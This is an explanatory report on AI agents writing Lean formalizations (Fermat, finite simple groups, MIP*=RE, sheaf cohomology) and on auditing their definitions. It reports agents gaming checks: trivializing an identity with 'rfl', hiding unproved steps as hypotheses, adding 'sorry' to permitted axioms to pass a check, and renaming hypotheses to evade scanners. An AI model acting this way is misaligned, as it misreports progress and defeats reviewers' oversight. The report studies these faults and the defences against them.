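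Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false statements early. On the ninth day, one of these was blocking a whole branch of the proof. An agent found the error at 10:10 a.m., and by 12:54 p.m. the agents had corrected the statement and proved the branch.

A reviewer failed to catch two false lemmas on the last day. For one of them, the reviewer had argued, without computing it, that a particular case worked. Another agent computed it and found a counterexample.

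The other lemma wrongly cancelled a factor r, going from r·F = r·G to F = G for two maps F and G. This can fail in a group. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. The cancellation would have been valid for maps that respect the group structure, but the lemma did not require F and G to do so. After another agent objected, the agent that had approved the lemma rechecked its argument and found its own mistake, about an hour and a half before the whole proof was complete.

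These reviews mainly looked for false statements, because trying to prove one wastes time. A true statement with a misleading name would pass. On the seventh day, for example, an agent noticed that a statement covered every integer i although its hypotheses could hold only when p − 1 divides 2i, so it was vacuous for other values of i. The agent concluded that the statement was true, which was all the project needed, but a reviewer for a shared library might have asked for an explicit restriction on i.

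The examples do not give an error rate. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic does not report how many statements the agents rejected or how many false ones they initially approved.

### Reusing the intermediate theorems

Buzzard told Anthropic that because the proof has many layers, it shows AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. The layering is good evidence that the agents' definitions supported the later layers of the same proof. Someone using the definitions in a different project needs to know whether they have their usual meaning, and they are often narrower than usual.

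The results that the agents named after Ribet, Wiles and Mazur are special cases of the classical theorems, and the project's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general theorem. The definitions of "modular" and "semistable" (a condition on how a curve behaves modulo primes) apply to a chosen equation for an elliptic curve. One curve has many equations, and mathematicians want such properties to belong to the curve itself. Someone who imported these definitions because of their names could prove a valid theorem about equations and present it as a theorem about curves.

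The code is also hard to audit. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, although a separate file explains how strong each named result is. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Anthropic asked Claude what could still go into Mathlib, and Claude suggested that people write new versions of the missing definitions, using its files as a reference. These new versions would join a long queue, since Mathlib had around 3,000 open pull requests by then, according to The Next Web.

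## The classification of finite simple groups, where the definitions are themselves AI-written

The classification of finite simple groups is a list of groups, so its formal statement needs a definition of everything on the list, and AI wrote most of those definitions. A mistake in one of them could make the statement wrong. By contrast, the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only natural numbers and powers, so a bad definition of "modular" could not have made it wrong.

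### What the classification says

A group is a collection of transformations that includes the inverse of each member and the result of doing any two members in succession. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same are an example. Two groups are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the labels on their members.

Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. A group is simple if it has more than one element and its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity alone. (A normal subgroup is one that mathematicians can divide out, which leaves a smaller group.) As Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains, every finite simple group is one of these:

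- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the hours on a clock with 7 hours
- an alternating group, which consists of half the permutations of five or more symbols
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", most of which consist of matrices over finite number systems
- one of 26 sporadic groups, which fit into none of the families

The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³.

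One formula with a few parameters can define a whole family of groups. The sporadic groups have no common formula, so the statement needs a separate definition for each. A participant in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) expected these definitions to be easy to write and proofs about them to be much harder. One way to define a group is to give a presentation, which names a few elements and the equations they satisfy. For example, a single element a with a⁴ = 1 gives the group of a four-hour clock. But one wrong equation can make a presentation define the wrong group. If someone adds a³ = 1 by mistake, then a = 1, and the group has only one element.

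*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) had already stated the classification in Lean, using presentations to define most of the sporadic groups. It replaced the proofs with an axiom, `omitted`, from which any statement follows, so it had no proofs that could have exposed a wrong presentation.

### Axiom's proof

On 26 October 2026 the startup Axiom released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

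The work exposed many problems in those articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it in a different way.

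Lean would reject a faulty argument, but it has no similar test for whether the definitions are correct. The formal statement of the classification is in the AI-written library Tau Ceti, in a file that imports over 900 others, which total more than 250,000 lines. In the Xena Project post, Buzzard estimates that around 5,600 lines determine the statement's meaning. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

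Other large theorems about groups don't have this problem. According to the Odd Order Theorem, one ingredient of the classification, every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that its building blocks are all commutative. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, lists a proof from July 2026. The theorem's statement is a single line that uses only Mathlib's existing definitions, so nobody needs to audit new ones to understand it.

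### What the proof rules out

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A much smaller classification shows how a proof can support a definition. Every group with four elements is isomorphic either to the four-hour clock or to the group of two light switches, whose elements are "do nothing", "flip the first", "flip the second" and "flip both". Suppose someone makes a mistake when defining these two groups in Lean:

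| Mistake | Is the classification still true? |
|---|---|
| The definition of the switch group gives the clock again | No, because the switch group is missing |
| Each group has the other's name | Yes |
| The list has an extra group with eight elements | Yes |
| "Is the four-hour clock" means "has an element g with g⁴ = 1" | Yes, trivially, because the identity satisfies this in every group |

A proof of the theorem shows only that no group is missing from the list, so it rules out the first mistake but not the others.

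The same reasoning applies to the sporadic groups. One of them, Co₁, comes from the symmetries of the Leech lattice, a regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions. The full symmetry group, Co₀, is not simple, because it has a normal subgroup consisting of the identity and the map that sends every point x to −x. Dividing out this subgroup gives Co₁. If an agent had forgotten to divide it out, the list would have contained Co₀ instead of Co₁. The statement would then have been false, because Co₁ is a finite simple group and would have been missing from the list, so Axiom could not have proved it.

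Suppose each of the 26 sporadic entries in the Lean statement defines one particular group, and none of the infinite families includes a sporadic group by mistake. The theorem then implies that each real sporadic group is isomorphic to one of the 26 entries. No two of the 26 real sporadic groups are isomorphic, so each matches a different entry, and no entry is left for a wrong or redundant group. The only mistake still possible in these entries is that some of the groups have each other's names.

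This supports Buzzard's claim better than a general appeal to the proof's difficulty does. It relies on facts from outside Axiom's proof, namely that the 26 groups exist, are simple and differ from one another. Even a reader who trusts none of the sporadic definitions can conclude that at most 26 finite simple groups lie outside the families as defined in Lean.

### What the proof leaves open

Wrong names would matter to anyone who reused the definitions. If the names M₂₃ and M₂₄ were swapped, the classification would still be correct, but a user could prove that "M₂₄" has 10,200,960 elements, when the real M₂₄ has 244,823,040.

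The families are harder to check because they are infinite, so counting their members can't reveal extra groups. Some redundancy is normal. Groupprops' *Classification of finite simple groups* notes that many families have a few small members that are not simple, and that some groups belong to more than one family. For instance, the alternating group on eight symbols is also a group of 4 × 4 matrices. Redundant entries make the theorem a little less convenient, but they can't lead its users to a false conclusion. Someone who applies the theorem to a simple group can discard any entry that is not simple.

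A family defined so broadly that it includes every group would be much worse. The classification would then have a very short proof, and all 26 sporadic definitions could be wrong without making it false. The 43.1 million lines are only partial evidence against such an error, because the agents were following the published argument and might not have noticed a shortcut.

Two tests that take little effort would help. The first is to ask an AI prover for a short proof of the statement, as the AnnalsChallenge team did with its theorems. The second is to list the lemmas that the final proof depends on. A proof that used a loophole would not depend on most of the library, whereas Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses nearly all of its intermediate theorems.

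A family that is somewhat too broad would probably have caused problems during the proof. Testa (2026), in lecture slides on the classification, calls the groups on the list the "known" groups. The proof supposes that an unknown simple group exists and considers the smallest one. Any smaller simple group inside it must be known, so the proof can use facts about the known groups to reach a contradiction. If the definitions had let in extra groups, the agents would have had to prove those facts for the extra groups too, and some of the facts would probably have been false. This reasoning fails for a family that includes every finite simple group, because no simple group would then be unknown.

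Axiom or anyone else could also prove the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple apart from some stated exceptions. That would rule out unwanted extra groups, but someone would still have to read the definitions of the families. If "of Lie type" meant "finite, simple and not otherwise on the list", the theorem and its converse would both be true but would give no information about groups.

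### Checking a group by its size

Höhn's *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) describes a separate library that constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and has the right order (number of elements). Höhn specified the objects, the theorems and the structure of the proofs, and OpenAI's Codex wrote the Lean code. No definition in the library may assume that the group it defines is simple or has the right order.

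Proofs of order and simplicity are enough to identify a sporadic group. According to the classification, two finite simple groups of the same order are isomorphic, with two kinds of exception. The alternating group on eight symbols and a group of 3 × 3 matrices both have order 20,160, and the Lie-type series B and C contain non-isomorphic groups of equal order. Neither exception involves a sporadic group. If someone proved that Tau Ceti's version of M₁₁ is simple and has order 7,920, it would have to be M₁₁. With 26 such pairs of proofs, an auditor could check every sporadic group by comparing 26 orders with a printed table, without reading how the library constructs the groups.

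The argument has to use the ordinary, informal classification. The Lean theorem would imply only that a simple group of order 7,920 is on Lean's list, and the auditor wants to check the contents of that list.

Höhn distinguishes groups of the same order by their involutions, the non-identity elements that are their own inverses. Höhn counts involutions up to conjugacy, so two count as one if some element of the group conjugates one into the other. The alternating group on eight symbols has two classes of involutions, while the matrix group of the same order, 20,160, has one. The Lean library already has proofs of the counts that separate series B from series C, but not yet of the counts for these two groups.

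### Comparing two definitions

Another check is to prove that two independently written definitions agree. For groups, this means constructing an isomorphism between the two groups and having Lean check it. Höhn mentions another public repository that reports proofs of order and simplicity for 14 sporadic groups, represented as permutation groups. Höhn's library also contains 12 of these, built from codes, lattices and other geometric objects. The two collections together cover 17 of the 26 sporadic groups, and the Monster is not among them.

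Höhn suggests connecting the two collections with isomorphisms, mainly so that results about one version of a group would apply to the other. The isomorphisms would also give an auditor evidence that the definitions are correct, since a mistake could survive only if both versions contained it. A shared mistake is unlikely when one author starts from a lattice and another from a set of permutations, but more likely when two AI agents copy the same presentation from the same faulty table. Axiom found errors in published tables.

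The comparison has to be between definitions, because a proof that two theorems are equivalent may be worthless. Any two true statements imply each other, so by this standard 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, as Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*.

One response is to limit what the proof of equivalence may use. Min and colleagues describe a checker, BEq+, that allows only simple computation. When it reports that two statements are equivalent, it is right 98.0% of the time, but it finds only 48.3% of the equivalent pairs. It can still accept n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n as equivalent, because it can prove each separately. Comparing two definitions of a property is safer, because a proof that they apply to exactly the same objects has to cover every object. It can't succeed just because some objects satisfy both definitions.

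### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The best model for checking deep definitions is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which people carried out before AI could write this kind of code. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the formalization community to check one of his proofs. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm that the proof was right. Contributors checked the hardest part in about half a year and finished the whole theorem in 2022, after a year and a half.

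The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, which Scholze and Dustin Clausen developed as a new foundation for parts of geometry and analysis. Min and colleagues note that the team had to formalize substantial parts of it before they could state the theorem. A reader who wanted to know what Lean had proved therefore faced the same difficulty as a reader of Axiom's classification.

The theorem's conclusion is that certain groups, written Extⁱ(A, B), are zero for every i > 0. This is awkward to audit because if the team had accidentally defined Ext so that it was always zero, the theorem would have been trivial and Lean would have accepted it.

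A small calculation would expose a definition of Ext¹ that always gave zero. For commutative groups, Ext¹(A, B) describes the ways to build a larger commutative group out of A and B. If A and B each have two elements, there are two ways, which give the integers modulo 4 and the product A × B. Ext¹(A, B) should therefore have two elements, but the faulty definition would give only one.

Unlike calculations, which test individual cases, a characterization can show that the whole definition is correct. Ext⁰(A, B) is the group of maps from A to B. The higher groups vanish when A is "projective", a condition that makes maps out of A easy to construct. Standard sequences connect the Ext groups of related objects. Together these properties determine Ext completely, much as two theorems determine Mathlib's zeta function. If these properties are proved in Lean, a reader can skip the long construction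 of Ext.

The Liquid Tensor team published a folder of examples of this sort alongside the proof, so readers could learn what the definitions meant without reading all of them. The examples are much shorter than the code they test. Axiom's classification could have a similar file, with the order of each sporadic group and some basic facts about each family. AI could write the proofs of these facts, as long as people read the statements.

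An earlier project shows how little evidence there is that a definition is correct when no theorems support it. In 2019 Buzzard, Commelin and Patrick Massot defined perfectoid spaces, which Scholze had introduced, in Lean. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that the definition combined more than 3,000 others. Lean did not yet have enough mathematics to do much with it, and Buzzard called the project a "gimmick". The three mathematicians at least understood every definition they had written, but nobody can assume the same of an AI that wrote 5,600 lines.

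### The Hodge conjecture, which has no proof

A pull request to Formal Conjectures proposes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. No proof exists to support the statement, and most open problems in Formal Conjectures need far fewer new definitions.

The conjecture is about smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex projective space. Each shape has cohomology classes, which record information about its holes in each dimension. Some pieces of the shape are also defined by polynomial equations, and the cycle class map assigns each of these pieces a cohomology class. The conjecture is that every class of a certain type, called a Hodge class, is a combination of these pieces' classes with rational coefficients. Mathlib does not have the cycle class map, so the pull request has to include it.

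A prover could catch crude mistakes. If the cycle class map sent every piece to zero, the conjecture would be false even for simple shapes. If only zero counted as a Hodge class, the conjecture would be trivially true. But a prover might easily fail to disprove a version with whole-number coefficients instead of rational ones. Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed in the early 1960s that this version is false, using counterexamples that require a good deal of topology.

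A better test is to prove a case that mathematicians already understand. Solomon Lefschetz proved the conjecture in the 1920s for the classes of pieces with one dimension fewer than the whole shape. A Lean proof of Lefschetz's theorem from the proposed definitions would test the cohomology, the Hodge classes and the cycle class map together. If the cycle class map were always zero, for example, the proof would fail.

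The theorem would still be true if only zero counted as a Hodge class, so the test also needs a nonzero example, such as the class of a line in the projective plane. Even then, a mistake that affected only smaller pieces could remain. A characterization of the cohomology itself would be stronger evidence, as it was for Ext. These checks would probably take more work than writing the definitions did, but until someone does them, the case for the statement depends on people reading those 10,000 lines.

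### The Stacks Project

In November 2026 Axiom announced a formalization of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong started in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is about 2,100 lines per page, and nearly seven times the size of Mathlib in Asher and Pellegrino's census.

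The agents worked in parallel within a loose hierarchy and found many of their own tasks. One of Axiom's Lean experts guided their style at first, and Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that the agents later developed taste on their own. Mehta does not describe how anyone matched the Lean definitions to the text, and does not mention an outside audit or any errors in the definitions.

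Hong said that the definitions should not "fight with each other". That matters in a library this size, but consistent definitions can still be wrong. The basic objects of algebraic geometry are called schemes. The simplest ones, affine schemes, each come from a single ring, and the others are affine schemes glued together. If the Lean definition of a scheme allowed only affine ones, every true theorem about all schemes would still be true, so the definitions would not conflict until someone needed a scheme that is not affine, such as the projective line. Mathlib already defines schemes, so this mistake is unlikely, but the agents could have made a similar one with any of the later notions they had to define themselves.

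The Stacks Project has an advantage over the classification. The text proves many facts about each concept and includes a chapter of examples and counterexamples. If the Lean versions of those facts are faithful, they are an unusually thorough set of tests for the definitions. However, the agents translated the facts too. An agent that cannot prove a lemma from a faulty definition might add an assumption to the lemma instead of correcting the definition, as Codex did when Srinivas tried to formalize a theorem about distributed computing. An auditor therefore has to compare the lemmas with the text too.

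Experts can estimate how common such errors are without reading all 16 million lines, by comparing a random sample of definitions with the text. If they checked 100 definitions and found every one correct, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. They should also read the most heavily used definitions, since a random sample could easily miss them and a mistake in one would affect thousands of theorems.

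## What reviewers found in definitions written by AI agents

Two projects have published their reviews of definitions written by AI agents. In the first, most of the problems were definitions with the wrong meaning. In the second, most were definitions that were correct but hard to reuse because they were poorly designed.

### The MIP∗ = RE project

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents formalized a central part of the proof of MIP∗ = RE. That theorem states that if a computer could establish that the answer to a question is "yes" through a search with no time limit, a referee can confirm that answer by questioning two untrusted provers who share quantum entanglement. The part the agents formalized concerns a test of whether the provers' answers fit a single low-degree polynomial. It shows that provers who usually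 pass must be doing almost the same thing as choosing such a polynomial and evaluating it.

Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean. They worked from a blueprint, a document that links each claim in the original paper to its Lean version and records whether that version is finished. Other agents reviewed the pull requests. People set the goals, resolved discrepancies between the paper and the code, and audited the final theorem.

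One step of the proof uses a random walk on the M points that the referee can ask about. Let W(u, v) be the probability that the walk starts at u, chosen uniformly at random, and then moves to v. The paper needs an identity between two matrices. For a function f on the points, it amounts to this:

½ Σ W(u, v) · (f(u) − f(v))² = (1/M) Σ f(u)² − Σ W(u, v) · f(u) · f(v)

The left side, called the Laplacian, measures how much f changes from one point to the next, which is related to what the referee tests. The right side is easier to analyse with standard tools. The proof uses the identity to switch between the two.

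On 27 March 2026, an agent defined the left side of an identity as its right side. The proof was then a single word, `rfl`, which tells Lean that two things are equal by definition. The agent's matrix had the correct entries, so no numerical test of the definition would have found a fault. But nobody had proved that this matrix measures changes between points, which a later chapter needed.

Automated reviewers noticed the problem 29 days later, and one fix described the identity as a "vacuous tautology". On 1 and 2 May, agents defined the Laplacian by its sum over pairs of points and proved that the two sides agree, mainly by expanding the square. Because the walk is equally likely to start at any point and W(u, v) = W(v, u), the f(u)² and f(v)² terms each contribute half of (1/M) Σ f(u)². A reviewer should therefore look closely when a paper needs an argument for an identity but the Lean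 proof is just `rfl`.

Reviewers found other definitions and statements that satisfied Lean but lacked what the proof needed:

| What the paper needs | What the agent wrote | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices that satisfy R² = R exactly and are close to given matrices that nearly satisfy it | The 1 × 1 matrix [1], on an unrelated space | The result had no connection to the given matrices |
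| The difference between each matrix and the average | Zero | The differences added up to zero, as they should, but so did their squares |
| A polynomial reconstructed from the available pieces | A reconstruction that used 0 for any missing piece | The polynomial could disagree with the real pieces |
| An average over random questions | An average over one fixed question | Provers who failed almost everywhere could still meet the condition |

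The second row has a simple analogue. The numbers 1 and 3 differ from their average by −1 and 1, which add up to zero. Replacing both differences with 0 preserves that sum but makes the numbers appear equal.

An automated reviewer flagged the fault listed in the first row before the merge, but its warning did not block the pull request. Someone filed an issue 19 minutes after the merge, and agents repaired the statement that night. Proving the repaired statement took until May.

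### More missing proofs, but better statements

Agents also turned unproved steps into hypotheses. An early version of the main theorem took a hypothesis called `MainFormalBridgePackage`, which contained the theorem's own conclusion and so made the theorem trivially true.

These shortcuts made the project look more complete than it was. On 29 April the code had only one `sorry` left, in the main theorem, but 114 of the 283 Lean declarations linked to the blueprint were still unfinished because their statements, proofs or dependencies were unsettled.

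On 8 May the project rejected a pull request that would have removed the last `sorry` by adding two unproved hypotheses to the main theorem. Over the next two days, one of the original paper's authors compared nine Lean statements with the paper and opened an issue for each discrepancy. From 11 May, agents had to restore the paper's statements even if this brought back a `sorry`. The number of missing proofs rose from one to a peak of ten. This was progress, because each new `sorry` marked a gap that a hypothesis had hidden. Agents completed the last missing proof on 23 May.

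By late July the project had accumulated 21,651 review comments and reports, which Lu and colleagues classify as follows:

| Category | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and agreement with the paper | 11,949 | 55.2% |
| Exposition and library design | 6,998 | 32.3% |
| Audit and execution infrastructure | 2,704 | 12.5% |

These figures count review entries rather than errors, and one problem can produce a comment, a reply, a report and an approval. Bot accounts wrote 17,032 of the entries. The shares are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 summarized the entries and a program sorted them by keyword. The program put 57% of the comments that opened discussions of specific lines in the first category, while a separate classification by other models put 37% there.

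GPT-5.4 identified 3,953 entries that reported a defect or a plausible risk. Only 713 had a visible repair in the same discussion. Agents may have made other repairs elsewhere, and some of the reported risks may have been false alarms.

### Automatic checks and what they miss

The team wrote automatic checks for some recurring faults. One scanner compares each hypothesis of a theorem with its conclusion and flags any hypothesis that uses mostly the same terms. Another searches the theorems linked to the paper for words such as `Bridge`, `Package` and `Assumptions`, which agents often used to name bundles of unproved steps. At first, both scanners only produced reports for reviewers. From 11 May they could also block a merge, which a check for `sorry` and extra axioms had been able to do since April.

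To see how common the second fault had been, Lu and colleagues ran the final version of the word scanner on older copies of the code. It flagged 63 declarations in the copy from 6 May and none in the copies from 11 May to 5 June. But an agent could satisfy the scanner just by renaming a hypothesis, so the fall to zero does not prove that the faults were gone. In its instructions for the May repairs, the team warned agents that renaming would not solve the problem.

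Neither scanner is designed to catch a definition like the Laplacian one, which had no extra hypothesis. Reviewers still had to compare definitions with the paper.

Agents can also tamper with a check. On 20 May an agent made a failing axiom check pass by adding `sorry` to the list of permitted axioms. An audit caught this 14 minutes later, before the change reached the main branch. The instructions for AI reviewers were harder to tamper with because the system loaded them from a protected copy, so an agent could not relax the rules for reviewing its own pull request.

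After the proof was complete, one of the original paper's authors and the team read the main theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic ones. The Lean theorem differs from the published one in two conditions, because the published conditions were wrong. For example, when the polynomial's degree is 0, the published theorem allows a parameter k to be 0, which makes the permitted error 0 too. The provers' answers would then have to match a constant polynomial exactly, which is impossible if they answer 0 at one point and 1 at another. The Lean version therefore requires k > 0.

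A difference between the Lean code and the paper is not always an agent's mistake. The team wrote 25 notes about 20 suspected discrepancies, and people decided whether to correct the paper, repair the code or leave both alone. Thomas Vidick has since used this library to complete a formal proof of MIP∗ = RE, which is good evidence that the library's main theorem is usable.

### An expert reviews the same project twice

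Reviewers of the MIP∗ = RE project had to ask whether agents were proving the right theorem. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) removed most of that uncertainty by writing the theorem statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions. They could then study whether the agents' own definitions were good enough for others to use.

Grothendieck's vanishing theorem is about sheaf cohomology. A sheaf assigns data to each open region of a space, and its cohomology groups measure obstacles to combining local data into global data. The theorem states that, for a large class of spaces, these groups are zero in every degree above the space's dimension.

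Claude Code followed a textbook proof and produced a version with no `sorry` on 4 April 2026. One of the two authors, an expert, spent a week reviewing its roughly 5,000 lines. Claude and Codex then spent two weeks working through the resulting checklist, and the same expert reviewed the code again.

The agents were good at specific repairs. They gave files sensible names and generalized every theorem the expert asked them to. For instance, several theorems assumed that a sequence of maps came from one particular construction, although the result held for any short exact sequence. In other places, an agent needed x = y but proved only that if x = 0, then y = 0. The agents fixed these too, even when it meant changing a lot of code.

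However, the agents rarely found similar problems without help, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. The expert considered only one of their 62 definitions well done. It describes the inclusion of a closed subset in a space. Mathlib already had the corresponding definition for open subsets, which the agents had probably copied.

Many of the other definitions were unnecessary. One gave a new name to the condition that n is less than the dimension of the space. Two others were essentially the same definition under different names. A definition of finitely generated subsheaves worked only for sheaves of commutative groups on a topological space, although the idea applies much more generally.

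Duplicate definitions can interfere with Lean's automation, which often matches expressions by their form and so can fail to apply a Mathlib lemma to an object that has a second name. One agent named a duplicate `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`. The name suggests cohomology and a limiting process, but the definition is equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and involves neither. The definition was correct, but someone who trusted the name would misread any theorem that used it.

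The expert also asked for a set of general lemmas about cohomology, so that other proofs would not depend on the details of its definition. The agents created a file for them, which made later proofs cleaner. But they added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines of mostly specialized results. They did better with the dimension of a space, which is a simpler concept.

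According to Ilin and Nugent, the agents could handle complaints when there was a clear way to check that the fix was complete, as with deleting a wrapper or removing a hypothesis. Choosing a good definition depends on what future users will need, which no test in the project measured.

Ilin and Nugent forbade agents to report that they were blocked and ordered them to finish every proof. This was fairly safe for the main theorem because its statement was fixed. In the MIP∗ = RE project, agents also wrote the statements, so the same order would have encouraged them to make a statement easier when they could not prove it. That team instead told agents to keep the `sorry` and record the obstacle.

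### Authors who checked their own formalizations

A statement can be wrong even if it uses only Mathlib's definitions. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes an earlier project of Ilin's on equations for the motion of charged particles. The theorem was meant to assume that certain functions are infinitely differentiable. The agent wrote `ContDiff ℝ ⊤`, which in Mathlib requires a function to be analytic, meaning that a power series gives its values near each point. This condition is stronger, because the function e^(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0, is infinitely differentiable but not analytic at 0.

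Neither the agent nor the mathematician noticed the error during ten days of work. Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, spotted it immediately after the announcement, in the only line he had checked. The corrected theorem requires only two or three derivatives, so it is more general than the intended one. At Gouëzel's suggestion, the project also proved that the equilibrium satisfies all 12 hypotheses, which shows that the theorem is not vacuous.

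*Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a blog post from the University of Washington's programming languages group UW PLSE, describes a student's attempt to check a paper on computer arithmetic. Rounding twice can give a different answer from rounding once. For example, 2.46 rounds to 2.5 and then to 3, but rounding it directly to a whole number gives 2. One remedy is to make the first step "round to odd", which chooses the neighbouring number whose last binary digit is 1.

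The student asked Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize the paper's eight theorems and then noticed that it had added hypotheses to some of them. The student asked Claude to prove one of these hypotheses from the paper's assumptions, and Claude eventually found a counterexample. The paper had not fully specified rounding to odd.

The student corrected the definition and excluded one number format, but Claude then found another counterexample, in formats with only one significant binary digit. In such a format, the neighbours of 3 are 2 and 4, or 10 and 100 in binary. Their only significant digit is 1, so both count as odd and the rule does not determine which one to use. The theorem did need an extra hypothesis, though a weaker one than Claude had added.

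After half a workday, Claude had proved four of the eight theorems as stated and one with a slight change. Two still had extra hypotheses, and one had no proof. Finishing all eight took nearly two workdays and over 5,000 lines of Lean. The student's approach is good for any unexplained hypothesis. The agent should either derive the hypothesis from the original assumptions or find a case where it fails. A counterexample may reveal a mistake in the paper.

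Unproved assumptions also appear in *EconCSLib* (2026), a library for research in economics and computation, where some Lean theorems assume a claim that they should prove. Its developers report that mismatches between a paper's statement and the Lean version, including these, are the most common problem so far. To check for mismatches, they built a page that shows each statement from a paper beside the Lean version and an AI translation of the Lean back into mathematical notation. The AI translates without seeing the paper. A person records whether the paper's statement and the Lean version match, and the library stores that judgment with a digital fingerprint of the Lean statement so that later changes to it can be detected.

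De Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) relied more on people in their work on Banach lattices, a general form of the function spaces used in analysis, in which elements have a size and some are larger than others. In *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval*, they found that models often changed definitions slightly in ways that greatly simplified the proofs, so they checked every definition that each theorem depended on, directly or indirectly. For one paper, the first Lean statement was so complicated that probably only a Lean expert could have understood it, and the group spent a lot of time finding a simpler one.

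David Muñoz-Lahoz built a shared library with AI to avoid repeating these checks for every paper. In *The Banach lattice Lean library*, Muñoz-Lahoz (2026) recommends asking the model only for definitions close to what the library already has, so that the model makes no design decisions. The group chose a pace at which people could understand and trust the code. Even so, one person working part-time needed only about two months to develop the library enough to formalize three research results. Another paper, *Order closure, order adherence and Fatou norms* (2026), has since used the library to verify all its results.

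Taylor, a member of the group, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that the formalizations of his own papers were correct. More than a dozen colleagues have also formalized papers. This is encouraging, but experienced Lean users were available to help, and they checked at least one newcomer's work. Their help matters because, as Gouëzel's example shows, a mathematician can understand a theorem perfectly and still not know what `⊤` means in Mathlib.

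### Patterns in the errors

When agents gave a definition or statement the wrong meaning, the error usually made a proof easier. They defined the Laplacian so that an identity became trivial, replaced awkward objects with zero, and assumed claims they were supposed to prove. Later proofs exposed many of these shortcuts because they needed facts that the easier version did not provide. Reviewers can look for such shortcuts first where an agent struggled.

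The misread `⊤` was a different kind of mistake. It came from a library convention, and no later proof depended on the missing generality. de Dios Pont and colleagues point out that using a theorem in another proof is a good test of its statement, but research papers contain many results that nobody uses again. A main theorem at the end of a project therefore needs especially careful reading.

Ilin and Nugent's agents proved the right theorem with definitions that were too specific, redundant or badly named. These design faults make a library harder to extend and audit, but they do not make its theorems false or misleading to someone who reads the definitions. If reviewers counted them together with errors in meaning, the sheaf cohomology project would look much less trustworthy than it is.

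A second opinion from AI helps, but several models can make the same mistake. In the Banach lattice group's work, five independent agents certified essentially the same argument, which was completely wrong. That argument was an ordinary written proof, which Lean could have rejected, but Lean can't detect a wrong definition that agents agree on. For *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), people chose the definitions, agents wrote the code and several AI models reviewed it. When a review found that a result claimed too much, the team corrected or narrowed the statement. They also kept a log of false, vacuous and circular approaches, with counterexamples, so that later agents would not repeat them.

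It is better to settle a statement's meaning before anyone tries to prove it. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every target statement first. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that revises a paper with its authors before formalizing it, because a statement can have several readings and Lean may verify the wrong one.

These reports don't show how often agents get definitions wrong. They cover only a few projects, which the teams involved chose to write about, and Ilin worked on two of them. The reviewers were mostly members of the teams, and the sheaf cohomology study relies on one expert's standards. Nobody planted errors or had a separate team search the finished code for mistakes the first reviewers missed. Experts missed errors in 11 of the 50 *Annals* statements, so these libraries may still contain errors even after a completed review.

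Most of this work used models from the first half of 2026. Taylor reports that code quality has improved dramatically since February, and Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to lead the formalization of a second part of MIP∗ = RE in under 300 hours. The 21,651 review comments come from the formalization of the first part, so we can't tell from them whether the newer model takes fewer shortcuts.

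## Tau Ceti, a library written and reviewed by AI

AI agents write, review and maintain the Lean code in Tau Ceti, and a definition can enter the library without a person reading it. People write the library's roadmaps, which set out the definitions and theorems that an area of mathematics needs. They also write the rubrics, which list what AI reviewers should look for.

The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, runs Tau Ceti as one of its three AI projects. Asher and Pellegrino counted 366,101 declarations in the library, 44% more than in Mathlib. Its roadmaps cover subjects from partial differential equations to the reductive groups that Buzzard wanted. Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib and follows its design decisions, but its developers require new material only to be "correct, formal, and reusable", and leave clarity and elegance to libraries that people curate.

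The roadmaps are mostly prose, with a little Lean. Their authors may use AI, but a person reviews every change. Anyone can report a problem in the code, and an agent then has to fix it.

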